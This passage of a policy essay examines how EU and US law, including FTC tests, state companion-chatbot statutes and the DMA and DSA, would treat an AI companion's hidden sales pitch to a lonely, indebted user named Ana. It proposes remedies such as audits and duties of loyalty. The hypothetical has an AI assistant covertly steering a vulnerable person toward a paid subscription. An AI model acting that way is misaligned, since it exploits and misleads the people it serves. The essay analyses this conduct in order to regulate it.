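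Preselection matters because many people keep the preselected option. Suppose 60 out of 100 users don't care, 25 want less personalised advertisements and 15 want personalised ones. If Meta preselects personalised advertisements, 25 people end up with the less personalised kind, but 85 do if Meta preselects that kind instead. Neither number would be a good measure of what people want.

We don't yet know what Europeans chose. The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), dated 21 May, said the Commission would seek evidence on uptake from Meta and others once the new model was in place. It also reported that a "significant percentage" of users withheld consent when Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's owner, asked to combine their data. Many people evidently will refuse if a company asks clearly enough, though the report doesn't give the percentage.

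Meta's new option limits the data Meta uses to select advertisements, but not their emotional content. Someone who chooses it could still see an advertisement that plays on a fear of being alone.

### The American tests

In the United States, the main federal law against this kind of selling is the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive" practices in commerce. Under the definition the FTC gave in 1983, a claim, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances and to affect their decisions. When a company targets a particular group, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react.

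That helps Ana, because the FTC would ask how a lonely person in debt would understand the assistant's words. If she would take them as impartial advice, hiding the promotion is probably deceptive. But if the company labels the offer and states the price clearly, the FTC may find that Ana wasn't deceived, even if the offer works only because she is desperate.

A practice can be unfair even if it doesn't create a false belief. The FTC must show that it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, that consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury, and that benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it. Losing several hundred dollars could be a substantial injury, but under the FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness, emotional distress alone usually won't count as one.

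The company's best argument is that Ana could have said no. The 1980 statement recognises that sellers can exert undue influence over highly susceptible buyers, and gives the example of fake cures promoted to seriously ill cancer patients. Ana's position is much less extreme, so an unfairness case would be uncertain.

Rules about billing are easier to enforce because regulators don't have to prove that a company exploited anyone's emotions. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 requires companies that sell subscriptions online to disclose the terms clearly, get informed consent before charging, and provide a simple way to cancel. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle FTC claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without their consent and made it hard to cancel.

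The FTC has also begun to examine companion chatbots. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including Meta, OpenAI and Character.AI's maker, to explain how they protect children and how they make money from users' engagement. The orders did not ban any practice. Naidu reports that the 36 groups that objected to Meta's use of chatbot conversations asked the FTC to go much further, by treating the practice as unfair and deceptive and finalising a proposed ban on Meta making money from minors' data.

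Some states have more specific rules:

- **Utah** has regulated mental health chatbots since May 2025. They must label advertisements and disclose sponsorship, and companies may not use what people tell them to select or customise advertisements, except to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself.
- **New York** has required AI companions to remind people that they are not human since November 2025, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. The companions must also have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts.
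- **California** has required companion chatbots to have a similar procedure since January 2026. They must also remind users known to be minors to take a break every three hours, and people harmed by a violation can sue.

Utah's law comes closest to covering Ana's case, but it applies only to chatbots that offer something like therapy, or that people could reasonably believe offer it. The New York and California laws would require reminders that her companion is a machine, but would not stop it from selling to her.

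Many states also let people opt out of targeted advertising. These laws typically define it as advertising based on what someone does on other companies' websites and apps. Ads that a company shows Ana based on her conversations with its own assistant can therefore fall outside the definition.

The federal government may also challenge state laws on AI. Naidu notes that an executive order President Trump signed on 11 December 2025 created a task force to contest them. The order also called for a federal law to override many state AI laws, but not those on child safety. Rules that protect teenagers are therefore politically safer than rules that protect adults like Ana.

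### Labels, consent and a 15-year-old user

Each of these changes to the case would have a different effect:

| Change | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| The company labels the offer as advertising | It no longer hides that it is selling, but may still be exploiting Ana's debt | The deception claim becomes much weaker, while the unfairness claim remains |
| Ana agreed to personalised advertising | Her data may be lawful to use if the consent was valid, but the bans on manipulation and exploitation still apply | It becomes harder to argue that the company misled her about her data, but the offer could still be unfair |
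| The user is 15 | Age is a listed vulnerability, and platforms may not use profiling to choose the advertisement | The FTC would consider how a teenager would understand the offer, but the federal children's privacy law covers only under-13s |

A 15-year-old may be able to consent to data processing in one EU country but not in another, because each can set the age anywhere from 13 to 16. The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans advertisements that directly urge children to buy something. In the United States, the FTC has tightened its children's privacy rule, and most companies had until 22 April 2026 to comply. They now need a parent's separate consent before they disclose a child's data for targeted advertising, but this doesn't help a 15-year-old. Contract law may help more, since most states let minors cancel most contracts.

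### Which remedies would help Ana

A label would protect Ana the least. In the bookselling experiment, more than half of the people who saw labels still chose a sponsored book, and failing to recognise an advertisement is only part of Ana's difficulty. Consent can come too early. She may have agreed to personalised advertising in a calm moment two years before the divorce, without knowing what the assistant would later learn about her.

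Lawmakers could instead ban companies from using inferences about debt or distress. That would stop staff from writing a message for indebted people and openly targeting them with it. The ban would be harder to enforce against a model that never uses the word "debt" but has learned that people who ask about minimum card payments at midnight respond well to sympathy. Regulators would have to check who received the message as well as which data the company used.

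A duty of loyalty would go further. The legal scholars Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog argue that companies entrusted with people's data should have to act in those people's best interests. An assistant bound by this duty could still mention the companion, but it would also have to mention free debt advice, or tell Ana that she can't afford €60 a month. Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen objected in 2019 that such a duty would conflict with what directors owe their shareholders. Courts may also find it hard to decide what is best for Ana, who might get a lot of comfort from the calls.

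Auditors could test part of this duty without deciding what is best for anyone. They could ask the assistant the same thousand questions twice, once when the company earns money from the subscription and once when it doesn't. If the assistant recommends the subscription 310 times in the first case and 80 in the second, the money is influencing its advice. This test wouldn't catch an assistant that gives equally bad advice both times.

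Separating advice from sales, as OpenAI promises to do in ChatGPT, would have prevented this conversation, because the assistant couldn't have made the pitch. A separate advertisement could still exploit Ana if it drew on the same conversation, so a stronger rule would also stop advertisers' software from using what she said about her troubles. Utah's law already does much of this for mental health chatbots. Combining the two protections would probably protect her better than the other remedies, because it doesn't depend on her noticing anything or on a court judging her interests.

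Somebody still has to check that companies comply. The DMA already requires the largest platforms to submit independently audited descriptions of how they profile consumers, and Meta filed its latest in March, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads, a €200M fine*. Auditors would also need to know what happened to the customers, such as whether people in debt fell behind on their rent after buying something, because a description of profiling methods won't show this.

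Regular reporting doesn't guarantee that a company fixes a problem. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) says the risk from scam advertisements remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Meta can still contest that finding. The Commission wants Meta to verify who its advertisers are and train the people who review advertisements, among other measures.

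An audit also makes fines more effective. If a company gains $G$ from a forbidden practice and faces a fine $F$ with probability $q$, the fine removes the expected profit only when

$$qF > G.$$

A €200 million fine makes a practice that earns €50 million unprofitable on average only if the chance of being fined is above 25%. Audits can raise that chance even if the maximum fine stays the same.

### What the industry says

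Meta argues that personalised advertising brings "huge benefits" to users, advertisers and the European economy. The BBC's *Meta warns of 'worse' experience for European users* reports that, after the 2025 decision, Meta warned the changes could give European users a "materially worse" experience and significantly affect its business there. In January 2026 Meta told investors that it had "aligned with the European Commission" on the less personalised option. Its worldwide advertising revenue has kept growing quickly since then, so a disaster is unlikely, though strong growth elsewhere may be masking some lost revenue in Europe.

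Advertising keeps services free for people who couldn't pay, but it doesn't need every kind of personal data to do so. Facebook made $16 a month from each American and Canadian user in 2022. If less personalised advertisements had earned it a quarter less, it would still have made $12. A chatbot company has a stronger case for using personal data, because each answer costs money to produce and its advertising business is new, but it could still match advertisements to the question alone.

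The objection made on behalf of small sellers has the best evidence. Small advertisers on Meta depended more than large ones on data about purchases on shops' websites, so a broad ban on tracking could hurt a workshop that makes shoes for people whose feet are different sizes. A ban on exploiting distress would hurt it very little, because it doesn't need to know about people's debts to find those customers.

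Compliance can also cost small companies much more per customer. A €300,000 audit costs 0.3 cents per user for a service with 100 million users, but €6 per user for one with 50,000. The EU's DSA partly addresses this by exempting the smallest companies from its rules for platforms and requiring independent audits only of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. A small companion app could therefore avoid the audit while seriously harming the few thousand lonely people who use it. A regulator could ask such an app for something much cheaper, such as the results of its own tests on people in debt.
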